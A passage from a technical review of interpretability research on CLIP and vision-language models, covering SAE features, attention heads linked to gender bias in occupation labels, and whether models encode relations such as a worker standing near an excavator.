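| "Parent with child" | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Child detector | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Co-occurrence feature | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Relation feature | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 4.3 |

All four features have an activation of at least 5 in the last photograph, so they would look alike in a collection of family pictures. A child alone is enough to activate the child detector. The co-occurrence feature activates when both people are present, however they are arranged, while the relation feature stays low unless they interact. The supposed parent feature responds partly to the people and partly to how they are arranged.

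An SAE's cutoff can make a feature that simply adds two people's contributions look as if it detects them together. Suppose the adult and the child each add 2 to a feature's score, and the SAE subtracts 3 and sets any negative result to zero. The feature's output is 0 for either person alone and 1 for both, even though each person's contribution doesn't depend on the other. Researchers should therefore also record the score before the cutoff.

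A large interaction effect doesn't mean that the feature represents parenthood, because picking up the child also brings the two people closer together, makes them overlap and bends the adult's arms. Photographs of the adult holding a large parcel, and of the child standing directly in front of the adult, would help test whether the feature responds to these changes instead. Even if the feature passed those checks, it might represent only "holding a child", and then it would fire just as strongly for a nurse holding a child. The researcher would also need to repeat the test with many pairs of people, since results from four photographs could reflect something peculiar to one child or one room.

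*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a simpler test of this kind for objects. The researchers edited the front camera image and left the vehicle's past motion and intended route unchanged. Adding a stop sign changed the activations of several SAE features and shortened the model's planned driving distance. The researchers divided each change in activation by the feature's usual variation so that a shift of 3.0 in one feature could be compared with a shift of 0.3 in another. A study of workers and excavators on construction sites is closer to the four-image test because it varies the relation as well as the objects.

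### Unnatural images and near duplicates

Most researchers would edit existing photographs rather than take four new ones. But removing the child from the adult's arms leaves the adult cradling nothing. CLIP was trained on few pictures like that, so activation could drop because of the strange pose rather than the missing child. Insertion tests have the same weakness, since a few patches on a blank background don't look like a photograph.

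Image editors also make unrequested changes. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) therefore includes an automatic check on each edited image. The check marks the region that should change, aligns the two versions, and accepts the edit only if the image changes enough inside that region and very little outside it. This would catch a repainted clinic wall but not the empty arms, because the arms are supposed to stay the same.

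Changes inside the model can be just as unnatural. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that steering usually needed values outside the feature's observed range to produce interesting results. The researchers suspect this is because related features are normally active together, while steering changes only one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that when three features of a language model were lowered together, its answers to introspective questions collapsed into placeholder text. A group of words that usually appeared in those answers disappeared, but because of the collapse, this is not good evidence that the features produce those words.

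If a model has two near-duplicate features for "adult holding child", suppressing one may barely affect the output, as with CLIP's redundant neurons. The two can also divide the cases between them, with one firing for women holding babies and the other for men holding toddlers. In the four-image test, either feature could then look inactive or narrower than what the model represents.

One remedy is to suppress similar features together. Joseph and colleagues did this to keep words written on objects from misleading CLIP. They started with features that became more active when they added text to images, then included any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one of these. Suppressing the resulting 495 features raised accuracy on one set of misleading images from 54 to 79 percent and lowered it by 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For a parenthood feature,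 a threshold this low might also remove features for children or families in general.

Raising a feature can lead researchers to credit it with effects that come from similar features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that, in language models, steering a feature with close neighbours in the dictionary also pushes the model along the neighbours' directions. If raising "adult holding child" makes CLIP favour the word "mother", some of the effect may come from a nearby feature for women or babies.

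## Occupation and gender in CLIP's attention heads

Researchers can divide CLIP's computation by attention head instead of into SAE features. This needs no extra training because the heads are already part of the model. The best evidence on occupations comes from this approach, mostly from images of people at work.

### Splitting the image vector by head

CLIP compares captions with a single vector for the whole image, which it computes from the class token. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, could write this vector as a sum. Leaving out a rescaling step, it is

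$$v = v_0 + \sum_{l} m_l + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} c_{l,h}, \qquad c_{l,h} = \sum_i P\,\alpha_i\, W\, z_i$$

Here $v_0$ comes from the class token's starting value, $m_l$ from the MLP in layer *l*, and $c_{l,h}$ from head *h* in that layer. Within a head, $\alpha_i$ is the class token's attention weight on token *i*, $z_i$ is that token's vector, and $W$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies. $P$ maps the result into the space that images and captions share.

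The match score between an image and a caption splits up in the same way, so each head adds to or subtracts from it. Suppose CLIP must choose between "doctor" and "nurse" for a photograph of a female doctor. A head that responds to equipment shifts the balance 0.02 towards "doctor", a head that responds to people shifts it 0.05 towards "nurse", and everything else shifts it 0.01 towards "doctor". "Nurse" therefore scores higher by 0.02. If researchers ablate the people head by replacing its output with its average, which shifts the balance only 0.01 towards "nurse", "doctor" scores higher by 0.02 and the label changes.

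The large version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, has 24 layers of 16 attention heads, or 384 heads in total. Only the last four attention layers contribute much directly to the sum. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of all the MLPs with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.25 to 74.12 percent, and averaging the earlier attention layers also made little difference. Earlier layers still matter because later heads use their output, so some of the information in a late head's contribution may come from an earlier head.

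### Labelling heads with text

Each head's contribution lies in the same space as the captions, so text can describe it. Gandelsman and colleagues' TextSpan algorithm chooses descriptions for each head from 3,498 that they generated with ChatGPT. It picks the text whose match with the head's output varies most from image to image, removes that text's direction from the outputs and the other texts, and repeats.

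Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1). The candidate texts are "a woman", with the direction (1, 0), "an office", with (0, 1), and "a woman in an office", with (0.8, 0.6). The scores for "a woman" are 3, −3, 3 and −3, which have a variance of 9. The variance is 6.12 for "a woman in an office" and 1 for "an office". TextSpan picks "a woman" first and removes its direction, which leaves "a woman in an office" with (0, 0.6) and a variance of 0.36. "An office" still has a variance of 1, so it comes second. TextSpan therefore ranks the combined text below both of its parts, and the same could happen to a description of a role.

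With 60 texts per head, Gandelsman and colleagues could reconstruct enough of the heads' outputs to reach 72.77 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Some heads had a clear theme, such as colours, letters or the number of objects, but others did not.

The most important head for occupations is L23H4, head 4 in layer 23, the last layer (counting from zero). Its first five texts were "Playful siblings", a young person, three people, a woman, and a man. An older convolutional CLIP has separate neurons for gender and age, but this head seems to represent both, along with the number of people.

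A head's label can also predict the effect of removing it. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CLIP tends to misclassify waterbirds shown on land. Ablating the heads labelled as responding to locations raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.7 to 72.9 percent. Ablating random sets of heads instead gave at most 57.7 percent in five trials.

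### Reading a head from its weights

TextSpan's labels depend on the images that researchers run through the model. A head that distinguishes nurses from doctors would not get that label if the images contained neither. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, avoid this dependence by analyzing the matrix $W$ directly. They split it into 64 pairs of directions. In each pair, the head reads one direction from the residual stream and writes the other back. They then describe each direction with a few phrases from ConceptNet, a vocabulary of over a million concepts. The method still uses an average image vector to line up images with text, but it doesn't need images to find what a head does.

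Gentile and colleagues summarize L23H4 as a head that encodes people. One of its directions may respond to any pair of people, related or not. It matches "father and daughter" best, but the next four phrases are "two children", "both periodicals", "both cities in california" and "two pennies worth", which all involve the number two. The phrases for the head's strongest directions also include "father and son", "couples together" and "mother son", which sound like the family relations a parent feature would need but also describe pairs.

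### Doctors, nurses and L23H4

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether particular heads make CLIP's occupation labels depend on gender. They used ViT-L/14 and 25,416 images from FACET, a dataset annotated with people's occupation, gender and age. CLIP chose the correct occupation from 42 options 64.3 percent of the time.

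CLIP's errors differed greatly between men and women. It labelled 78.2 percent of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4 percent of male doctors. It made the reverse error more often for men, labelling 20.1 percent of male nurses as doctors but 3.1 percent of female nurses. The labels differed significantly by gender in 19 of the 42 occupations.

To measure the size of these differences, Yasser and colleagues used Cramér's V. For two genders, it is

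$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / N}$$

where *N* is the number of images and $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts are from those expected if gender made no difference. V is 0 if the labels have the same distribution for men and women, and 1 if the two groups never receive the same label. CLIP labelled 71 of the 180 male doctors and 140 of the 179 female doctors as nurses. Counting only "nurse" against all other labels, $\chi^2$ is 55.7 and V is 0.39. With all the labels counted separately, V is 0.399.

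They looked for the responsible heads in three steps:

1. For each head and occupation, average the head's contribution over all images of that occupation.
2. Compare this average with text for the occupation, such as "doctor" and "physician", and with text for each gender, such as "woman" and "she".
3. Flag the head if it matches one gender clearly better than the others and also has some match with the occupation. Two thresholds define "clearly" and "some".

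This picked out four heads: L23H4, L21H2, L21H10 and L22H14. Yasser and colleagues also ran TextSpan with occupations and demographic groups added to the list of texts, and it again assigned descriptions of men and women to L23H4. Then they ablated the heads separately and together. The table gives the percentage of doctors who received each label.

| Heads ablated | Men labelled doctor | Men labelled nurse | Women labelled doctor | Women labelled nurse | V |
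|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 39.4 | 13.4 | 78.2 | 0.399 |
| L23H4 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 26.3 | 60.9 | 0.237 |
| All four | 38.3 | 36.7 | 29.6 | 55.3 | 0.212 |

Ablating L23H4 nearly doubled the number of female doctors that CLIP labelled correctly, from 24 to 47, and hardly changed the labels for men. Most of the women CLIP stopped labelling as nurses were labelled as doctors rather than something unrelated, so the ablation probably didn't simply damage the model. But CLIP still labelled most female doctors as nurses with all four heads ablated, which means much of the bias comes from elsewhere.

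Across all occupations, ablating the four heads lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy slightly, to 64.7 percent. As a control, Yasser and colleagues ablated four randomly chosen heads from the same layers and repeated this ten times. V stayed at 0.381 on average.

It is unclear what the 0.381 measures. The paper describes it as an average over the occupations with significant gender differences, but the five highest values it lists for single occupations average only 0.336. The figure may instead come from pooling all the images. It would then partly reflect which jobs men and women have in FACET, so even a perfect classifier would score above zero. The results for single occupations don't have this problem.

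### Gains for women and losses elsewhere

Ablation improved accuracy in 11 of the 19 occupations with significant gender differences and reduced it in seven. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points for doctors and 5.7 for soldiers, but fell by 5.4 for nurses. We would expect the drop for nurses if the heads push women towards "nurse", because that push gives the right answer for female nurses.

The craftsman results show a similar trade-off within one occupation. CLIP labelled 38.6 percent of female craftsmen as sellers, compared with 14.2 percent of the men. Ablating L23H4 raised the share of women labelled correctly from 31.6 to 39.2 percent but lowered the share of men from 41.5 to 38.6 percent. Because the sample had many more men, CLIP labelled 12 more women correctly but 17 fewer men. The gap closed partly because CLIP got worse at recognizing male craftsmen. These results support Yasser and colleagues'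 choice to present ablation as a way to diagnose bias, not to remove it.

The same method did not localize age bias. CLIP recognized 89.3 percent of young guards but only 44.8 percent of older ones. Ablating the three heads the method had flagged for age, which again included L23H4, left accuracy on older guards at 44.8 percent and slightly raised V for guards. Over all occupations, V for age fell only from 0.224 to 0.222. Age information could be spread over many heads, or the method could be poor at finding it. The evidence on guards is also thin, since only 29 guards were older.

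### The problem of circularity

Yasser and colleagues tuned their two thresholds on the same measure they used to report success. They tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that lowered V the most without lowering accuracy. With that many attempts, some sets of heads might lower V by chance.

They give three replies. First, the search chose thresholds rather than heads, and the heads' scores didn't depend on the ablation results. This is weak, because the thresholds determine which heads get ablated. Second, ablating random heads from the same layers had no effect. This is better, but it compares the best of many attempts with the average of ten. Third, TextSpan and the changes in individual labels support the same conclusion, and the search optimized for neither.

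A rough calculation also suggests that tuning can't explain the whole effect. V varied between the random sets with a standard deviation of 0.002. If the variation is roughly normal, the largest reduction in V among 2,400 random sets would be about 0.007, much smaller than the 0.019 Yasser and colleagues found. The same procedure produced almost no improvement for age, which is further evidence that tuning isn't the whole explanation. Choosing the thresholds on half of the images and testing them on the other half would settle the question.

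Ablating a head removes everything it encodes, which is a harder problem to fix. L23H4 also responds to age and the number of people, so the change in labels may not be due to gender alone. If female doctors in FACET appear beside a patient more often than male doctors do, the head's response to the number of people could contribute to the difference. The small effect on male doctors makes gender the likelier explanation, but editing the second person out of the images would test this directly.

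### Separating occupation heads from gender heads

In an earlier study, *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) also found L23H4, using a different method and different images. This supports L23H4 more strongly than any of the three replies. They tried to separate the heads that carry the target attribute, such as an occupation, from those that carry a confounding attribute, such as gender.

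Yeo and colleagues looked at images where the confounding attribute points to the wrong answer, such as a woman in an occupation that CLIP associates with men. For each image, they found the head that contributed most to the choice between the correct label and its main rival. If CLIP labels such an image correctly, the occupation heads have probably outweighed the gender heads, and if it doesn't, the reverse is likely. The researchers therefore assigned heads that were more prominent in the errors to gender, and those more prominent in the correct answers to occupation.

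The images came from GenderBias-VL, a collection of artificially generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. Yeo and colleagues used 25 occupations to find the heads and the other 152 to test them. In ViT-L/14, the main gender head was L23H4, and the occupation heads were L23H1, L22H2, L23H3 and L23H12.

They then ablated the gender heads and strengthened the occupation heads along directions that distinguish the two competing jobs, using visual differences listed by GPT-4o. The table shows the average difference in accuracy between men and women for ViT-L/14, in percentage points.

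| Change to the model | Ten most biased occupations | All test occupations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 12.9 |
| Ablate gender heads | 43.7 | 10.7 |
| Strengthen occupation heads | 24.8 | 10.3 |
| Both | 18.0 | 9.8 |
| Both, on random heads | 35.3 | 14.6 |

Ablating the gender heads helped much less than strengthening the occupation heads. This suggests that CLIP relies on gender partly because its evidence about the job is too weak to outweigh it. The control, which changed random heads, increased the gap overall but reduced it considerably for the ten most biased occupations. Some of the improvement for those occupations therefore doesn't depend on having found the right heads.

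The occupations with the largest gaps included lawyer, chief executive and security guard, all held mostly by men. CLIP recognized male lawyers much more often than female ones, but did about equally well on male and female legal secretaries. The gap was generally larger for occupations with a higher share of men in the workforce. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the mix of men and women shown in each job in CLIP's training data.

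### Tools and places in the occupation heads

To find out what the occupation heads respond to, Yeo and colleagues had a vision-language model caption each image and measured how much each word contributed to the caption's match with the heads' output. For the gender heads in ViT-L/14, the top words included "male", "female", "his" and "her". For the occupation heads, they included "office", "desk", "construction", "laundry", "factory" and "hospital". "Stethoscope" ranked high for one of the occupation heads.

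Heat maps from the smaller ViT-B/16 are consistent with this. For a civil engineer, the occupation heads focused on a helmet and plans; for a receptionist, on a desk with a computer; and for a web developer, on a computer. The maps for larger models were noisier, and Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that these maps may not match human reasoning.

The word lists probably overstate the role of objects. The captioning prompt asked the model to describe visual features that correlate with the person's occupation, so the captions were bound to mention desks and stethoscopes. The method could detect a head that responds to how a nurse leans over a bed only if the caption mentioned the posture. Neither the words nor the heat maps show whether the label depends on the objects. Removing the helmet and plans from the engineer's picture would test this.

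Independent descriptions also suggest that at least two of the four occupation heads in ViT-L/14 respond mainly to places. TextSpan's first texts for L22H2 are "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station", and Gentile and colleagues also classify it as a location head. The texts for L23H3 include "Bustling city square" and "Modern airport terminal".

L22H2 also appears in Yeo and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, where they classify it as a head for the background, the confounding attribute in that dataset. The same head thus counts as a source of error when CLIP classifies birds but as useful evidence when it classifies occupations. A hospital ward is useful evidence that someone is a nurse, but it would mislead CLIP about a visitor, just as a lake misleads it about a landbird.

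Clothing is harder to assign to either occupation or gender. In the largest model, ViT-H/14, "suit" was a top word for several individual occupation heads, but "suit" and "uniform" were also among the top words for the gender heads. A suit can be evidence of both a job and a gender, so removing everything related to gender could also remove useful evidence about the job. The separation is also incomplete in ViT-L/14, where "female" is among the top words for L22H2.

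### Gender-linked features on CelebA

An SAE can separate gender cues more finely than ablating a whole head can. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* uses one to separate the cues behind a CelebA gender classifier into features, such as those for beards and blond hair. The SAE's input is CLIP's final image vector, so one feature can combine the outputs of several heads.

The SAE is hierarchical because it trains with several values of *k*, the number of active features, at the same time. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors:

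$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \alpha_i \lVert x - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ strongest features and $\alpha_i$ is a weight. In the toy example from the start of the report, with *x* = (3, 1, 2), keeping only the strongest feature gives (3, 0, 0) and an error of 5. Keeping two gives an error of 0.16. With equal weights, the loss is 5.16. Most of it comes from the single-feature reconstruction, so training favours a strongest feature that describes as much as possible by itself. The intention is for the strongest features to capture broad concepts and the later ones to add detail.

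The researchers named features by comparing their directions with CLIP's vectors for words, and validated just over 120 concepts, a small part of what the SAE uses. In one version with 6,144 features, about 1,050 were active on a typical ImageNet image. Beards and hair colour may therefore be the easiest gender cues to name rather than the most important ones. Face shape, for example, could influence the classifier through features with no clear name.

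CelebA has no occupation labels in this analysis, so it can't show how these cues affect the choice between "doctor" and "nurse". Training an SAE on L23H4's output for FACET would help, because researchers could then remove gender-related features while keeping those for age or the number of people.

### What an occupation label rests on

The results for doctors and nurses allow a rough comparison of the effects of gender and occupation. CLIP labelled 91.6 percent of female doctors and 76.6 percent of male doctors as either a doctor or a nurse, so it usually identified them as medical workers. The obvious evidence for this is their equipment, clothing and setting. The table includes only people who received one of these two labels before any ablation, and shows how many of them CLIP labelled as nurses. It is calculated from the percentages that Yasser and colleagues report.

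| Annotated occupation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 51% | 85% |
| Nurse | 69% | 96% |

The share is 18 points higher for nurses than for doctors among men, and 11 points higher among women. It is 34 points higher for women than for men among doctors, and 27 points higher among nurses. CLIP distinguishes the two jobs to some extent, but perceived gender is associated with a larger change in the label than the job is.

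This comparison doesn't isolate gender, because the men and women may also differ in other ways. For example, female doctors in the photographs might wear scrubs more often and white coats less often than male doctors. The ablation of L23H4 is therefore evidence that information about the person plays a causal role, but not that gender alone does. The annotated occupations may have a similar weakness, because an annotator who sees only a photograph also has to rely on clothing and equipment.

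In these models, an occupation label seems to depend on tools, setting, clothing and perceived gender. The evidence is causal for the heads but mostly descriptive for the tools and clothing. None of it requires CLIP to represent what one person is doing for another. FACET has a "patient" class that would have partly tested whether it does, but Yasser and colleagues removed it along with nine other temporary roles, so CLIP never had to distinguish the person using the stethoscope from the person on the examination table.

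## Whether models encode the relation or only who and what is present

A model can label occupations fairly well without representing how two people relate. Researchers have tested more directly whether models encode relations, but mostly with shapes and objects, which are easier to arrange for an experiment.

### Judging same and different

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, studied one of the simplest relations, whether two objects are the same. They fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on images of two small coloured shapes, which counted as "same" only if both colour and shape matched. In a harder task, each image contained two pairs, and the model had to judge whether the same relation held within both. Two red squares beside two blue circles count as "same", and so does one mismatched pair beside another. Models that started from CLIP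 or DINOv2 got at least 97 percent of new images right on both tasks.

The CLIP models processed the objects first and compared them later. In roughly the first half of the network, each object's patches attended mostly to other patches of the same object. Attention between the two objects peaked at layer 5 or 6, depending on the task. In the deeper layers, the object patches attended almost entirely to the background. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the processing had moved into background tokens, which would fit what Darcet and colleagues found about outlier tokens.

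Lepori and colleagues edited the activations to see what each stage contributes. In the early layers, they could copy one object's colour into another without disturbing its shape, and the model's answer changed accordingly. For the later stage, they trained a linear probe on the harder task to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, which gave them one direction for "same" and one for "different". At layer 5, adding the "different" direction to a matching pair reliably made the model treat it as mismatched, whatever its shapes and colours. Adding the "same" direction to a matching pair had little effect. In deeper layers the probe stayed accurate but the edit stopped working, a gap much like the one Huang and Chang found in their counting model.

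The model could compare only some kinds of content. Lepori and colleagues replaced the colour or shape information of both objects with new vectors, either identical or different, and checked whether the model's answer matched. It matched most often when the new vectors were sums of two real colours or shapes, and less often when they were blends of two. Vectors with each entry sampled from the range of real values rarely worked, and random vectors never did. Because some new vectors worked, the model must have learned more than a list of matching objects.

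Vision transformers don't always learn this two-stage process. A model trained from scratch on the harder task stayed at chance. It reached 94.1 percent accuracy on new images only when Lepori and colleagues added two training losses, one that made it store colour and shape separately and one that made its attention follow the stages in order. Even then, it scored only 77.4 percent on combinations of colour and shape it had not seen in training.

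These experiments show that a vision transformer can represent a relation as a single direction and use it. But the researchers trained the models specifically on that relation, whereas nobody trained CLIP specifically on the parent relation that its features supposedly encode. "Same" is also symmetric, unlike "parent of", where swapping the two people reverses their roles.

### Binding properties to objects

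To represent roles, a model also has to attach each property to the right person, which researchers call binding. An image of a woman in scrubs beside a man in a suit contains the same people and clothes as an image of a woman in a suit beside a man in scrubs.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (*Visual symbolic mechanisms*, 2025) studied how the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B binds colours to shapes. They found that it uses an object's position as an index. When it describes an object, attention heads in layers 18 to 21 of its language model compute the object's position, and heads in layers 21 to 27 then retrieve the features from that position.

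They tested this by swapping the positions of two objects inside the model without changing the image. For positions A and B, they averaged the difference between the patches' keys over many images:

$$D_{A \to B} = \mathbb{E}[k_B - k_A]$$

They then added $D_{A \to B}$ to the keys of the patches at A and subtracted it from those at B. When asked for the colour of the shape at A, the model now gave the colour of the shape at B. The swap was 93 to 99 percent effective, depending on the positions.

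Binding got worse when objects looked alike. In grids of 16 objects, the model identified the missing item in a caption 79 percent of the time when the objects were distinctive, but only 59 percent when they shared colours and shapes. Assouel and colleagues then replaced the activation that carries position with an average from the distinctive images, which raised accuracy to 70 percent, so weak position information causes about half of the drop. These tests used coloured shapes, but several nurses in matching scrubs would pose a similar problem.

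If a model knows where two things are, it may not need a separate feature for the relation between them. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, provide evidence for this. They placed an object in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid and recorded the model's vector for the object's name in a question about the image. Subtracting the average over all the cells left a vector for the position, which they called a spatial ID:

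$$\Delta(i, j) = \phi(i, j) - \bar{\phi}$$

Here $\phi(i,j)$ is the vector for the name when the object is in cell (*i*, *j*), and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average. Across 11 models, using IDs averaged over many objects to change the position attached to a word reversed a typical model's answer about a spatial relation in just under 65 percent of photographs, compared with 29.5 percent for random vectors of the same length. Shifting one object's ID away from the other object also made the answer "far" more likely, and shifting it closer made "near" more likely.

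So the model may work out "near" from two positions when a question requires it. In that case, a search for a "near" feature in the image encoder could fail even though the model answers correctly. A linear probe could fail too. Suppose a worker and an excavator can each be on the left or the right of an image. They are near each other if they are on the same side. If a score simply adds a contribution from the worker's position, $w$, to one from the excavator's, $e$, then

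$$(w_L + e_L) + (w_R + e_R) = (w_L + e_R) + (w_R + e_L)$$

The two near arrangements, on the left of the equation, have the same total as the two far ones on the right, so no such score can separate near from far when all four arrangements are equally common. The probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the positions, or if some arrangements are more common than others.

Position information may also be spread widely across the image. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, studied five models and concluded that information about the order of objects comes mainly from the vision encoder, while the language half plays a secondary role. They trained probes on the patches of three objects to predict which came first, second or third. When they applied the probes to background patches, each patch was generally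 assigned the position of the nearest object, and the predictions formed stripes across the image. The stripes alone are weak evidence, because a patch below the leftmost object is also on the left and may encode only its own position. More convincingly, Cui and colleagues corrected up to 55 percent of the models' mistakes about spatial relations in ordinary photographs by strengthening the encoder's spatial information on every image token.

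### A worker near an excavator

The most thorough test of whether a model encodes a relation or just the presence of two things comes from construction safety. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Xiaoshan Zhou edited photographs of building sites to make 355 pairs. Both images in a pair show the same excavator and the same pasted-in worker, who is close to the machine in one image and well clear of it in the other, on roughly the same strip of ground. A third version of each scene has no worker. Zhou asked two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, to answer "hazard" or "safe" based on whether the visible worker was close enough to be at risk of being struck.

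The table shows how strongly each model favoured "hazard" on average, where a score above zero means that "hazard" is the likelier answer.

| Scene | Qwen: average score | Qwen: answered "hazard" | InternVL: average score | InternVL: answered "hazard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worker | −0.79 | 11% | 4.77 | 100% |
| Worker far away | 0.69 | 76% | 8.03 | 100% |
| Worker near | 1.31 | 85% | 9.06 | 100% |

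Both models respond to the distance between the worker and the machine, and Qwen scored the near image higher in 79 percent of pairs. But adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score by 1.48, while moving the same worker close to the machine raised it by only another 0.62. The worker's presence therefore had 2.4 times the effect of proximity in Qwen and 3.2 times in InternVL.

This ratio doesn't by itself show a mistake, because the question is about "the visible worker" and a scene with no worker should score low whether or not the model encodes distance. The false alarms are better evidence. Qwen labeled three-quarters of the far scenes hazardous, including 66 percent of those in the quarter with the most distant workers.

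The scenes provide three of the four images needed for the earlier test for a relation. They lack a version with the worker but no excavator, so they can't show whether Qwen responds to the worker alone or to the worker and excavator together. Zhou partly filled this gap with 200 unedited photographs. Qwen answered "hazard" for 2 percent of those with only a worker, 34 percent with only an excavator, 48 percent with the two far apart and 98 percent with the two close together. A worker alone is clearly not enough to prompt that answer. Proximity also appears to have a much larger effect here than in the edited pairs, but these photographs show different scenes and more extreme distances.

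### One feature or many

Zhou then tested how well Qwen's internal features encode the worker, the excavator and the distance between them. SAE features detected the objects fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.857 for the best worker feature and 0.826 for the best excavator feature. The best feature for near versus far, in layer 21 of the language half, scored only 0.548, barely above chance. Yet a linear probe on the same layer reached 0.82 on scenes not used in its training. Zhou concludes that the relation is spread across many units rather than encoded in a single feature.

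The probe's success complicates this conclusion. A linear probe scores an activation *h* as $w \cdot h + c$, where *w* is a single direction, so one direction in layer 21 does separate near from far at 0.82. The SAE didn't learn that direction, which isn't surprising, because the probe learned from near and far labels, while the SAE only learned to reconstruct activations. Lepori and colleagues also found their "same" and "different" directions with a probe.

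The SAEs were also small, with four times as many features as the activations had dimensions, compared with 32 times in Ro and colleagues' work. Zhou trained them on 44,907 images. For the probes, Zhou averaged the activations over all tokens into one vector per image. If the SAEs also received these averages, they were trained on fewer than 50,000 examples, compared with the 100 million that Stevens and colleagues used. Averaging would also dilute a feature that fires only on the worker's patches.

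The gap between 0.548 and the scores for objects may exaggerate the difference between objects and relations. The scores come from different layers, and they must also come from different images, since every near and far image contains both a worker and an excavator. Photographs with and without a worker can differ in many other ways that help a feature separate them, but the two images in a near-far pair differ only in where the worker stands.

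AUROC also compares images across scenes, which hides small changes within a pair. Qwen's answer scores ranked 79 percent of the pairs correctly but had an AUROC of only 0.681. A feature that rose slightly whenever the worker moved closer could have an AUROC near 0.5 if it varied much more from one site to another. Counting how often each feature ranks a pair correctly would detect such a feature.

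To find where the SAE lost the relation, a researcher could train two probes to distinguish near from far, one on the SAE's reconstructions and one on the remainder of the activations. The reconstructions captured about 80 percent of the variance in the activations. If only the probe on the reconstructions succeeded, the relation would be spread over several SAE features, as Zhou suggests. The SAE would have discarded the relation if only the probe on the remainder succeeded.

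### What the probe may have learned

The probe also may not detect distance. When Zhou asked Qwen whether a worker was visible, it answered yes for 69 percent of the near images and 55 percent of the far ones. A probe could score above chance by using this difference, without representing the excavator.

The worker's position in the frame is another possible cue. Zhou's original procedure placed the far worker as far from the excavator as the ground allowed, probably often near the edge of the picture. Keeping the worker on the same strip of ground controls for height in the image but not for distance from the edge. Varying the pairs so that the excavator is sometimes at the edge and the worker sometimes in the middle would remove the cue.

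The probe also failed on unedited photographs. Zhou tested it on 70 images that safety annotators had marked as violations and 70 that they had not, all showing a worker and an excavator. Its AUROC fell to 0.521, close to chance. The object probes transferred well, detecting workers in 96 percent of the photographs and excavators in all of them. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because the annotators judged whether the worker was within the machine's reach, not how close the two were in the image. But if the probe had found a general representation of "near", we would expect it to do better than chance.

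Zhou found a practical use for the probe on the edited pairs. When the probe indicated that a worker was far away, Zhou shifted Qwen's activations to make "hazard" less likely. Qwen then cleared 58 percent of the far scenes. Simply changing the threshold cleared 36 percent while catching the same share of near scenes. This shows that the probe's information can help someone correct the model, but not that Qwen normally uses it.

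Probes in the vision encoder reached only about 0.70, and the score rose through the language layers to its peak at layer 21. By then the model has processed a question that names the worker, the excavator and the danger zone. It may compute the distance because the question requires it, which would fit Kang and colleagues' results. So the study provides little evidence about whether an image encoder such as CLIP represents relations that nobody has asked about.

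The relation here is also spatial, and even a perfect "near" feature would not tell a mother from a nurse.

### Features with several dimensions

An SAE might also miss a relation because it gives each feature only one direction. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose replacing single directions with blocks, which are small groups of directions that switch on and off together. A block-sparse featurizer reconstructs an activation as

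$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

where $D_g$ contains the directions in block *g*, $z_g$ lists how much of each to use, and *S* is the set of active blocks. In the simplest version, *S* contains the *k* blocks with the largest $\lVert z_g \rVert$. This length shows how strongly the content is present, and the individual numbers in $z_g$ show which variety of it. If $z_g$ is (3, 4) for one patch and (4, 3) for another, the block is equally active on both, with a length of 5, but it represents different varieties.

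In an older image classifier, for example, individual neurons and SAE features each respond to a narrow range of curve orientations. A single block covers all orientations and encodes the angle in its internal numbers.

The same kind of splitting could explain Zhou's result. Imagine that a model represents "near" perfectly but in ten varieties, such as a worker to the left of the excavator, in front of it or under its arm. An SAE might learn one feature for each, active on a tenth of the near images and never on a far one. When a researcher compares a random near image with a random far one, the feature is higher on the near image 10 percent of the time and tied at zero otherwise. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is

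$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$$

That is almost exactly Zhou's 0.548. The length of a block that covered all ten varieties would score 1. But we might also see a score of 0.548 if the layer had no useful feature for distance, so the match shows only that single features can score low even when the layer represents the relation well.

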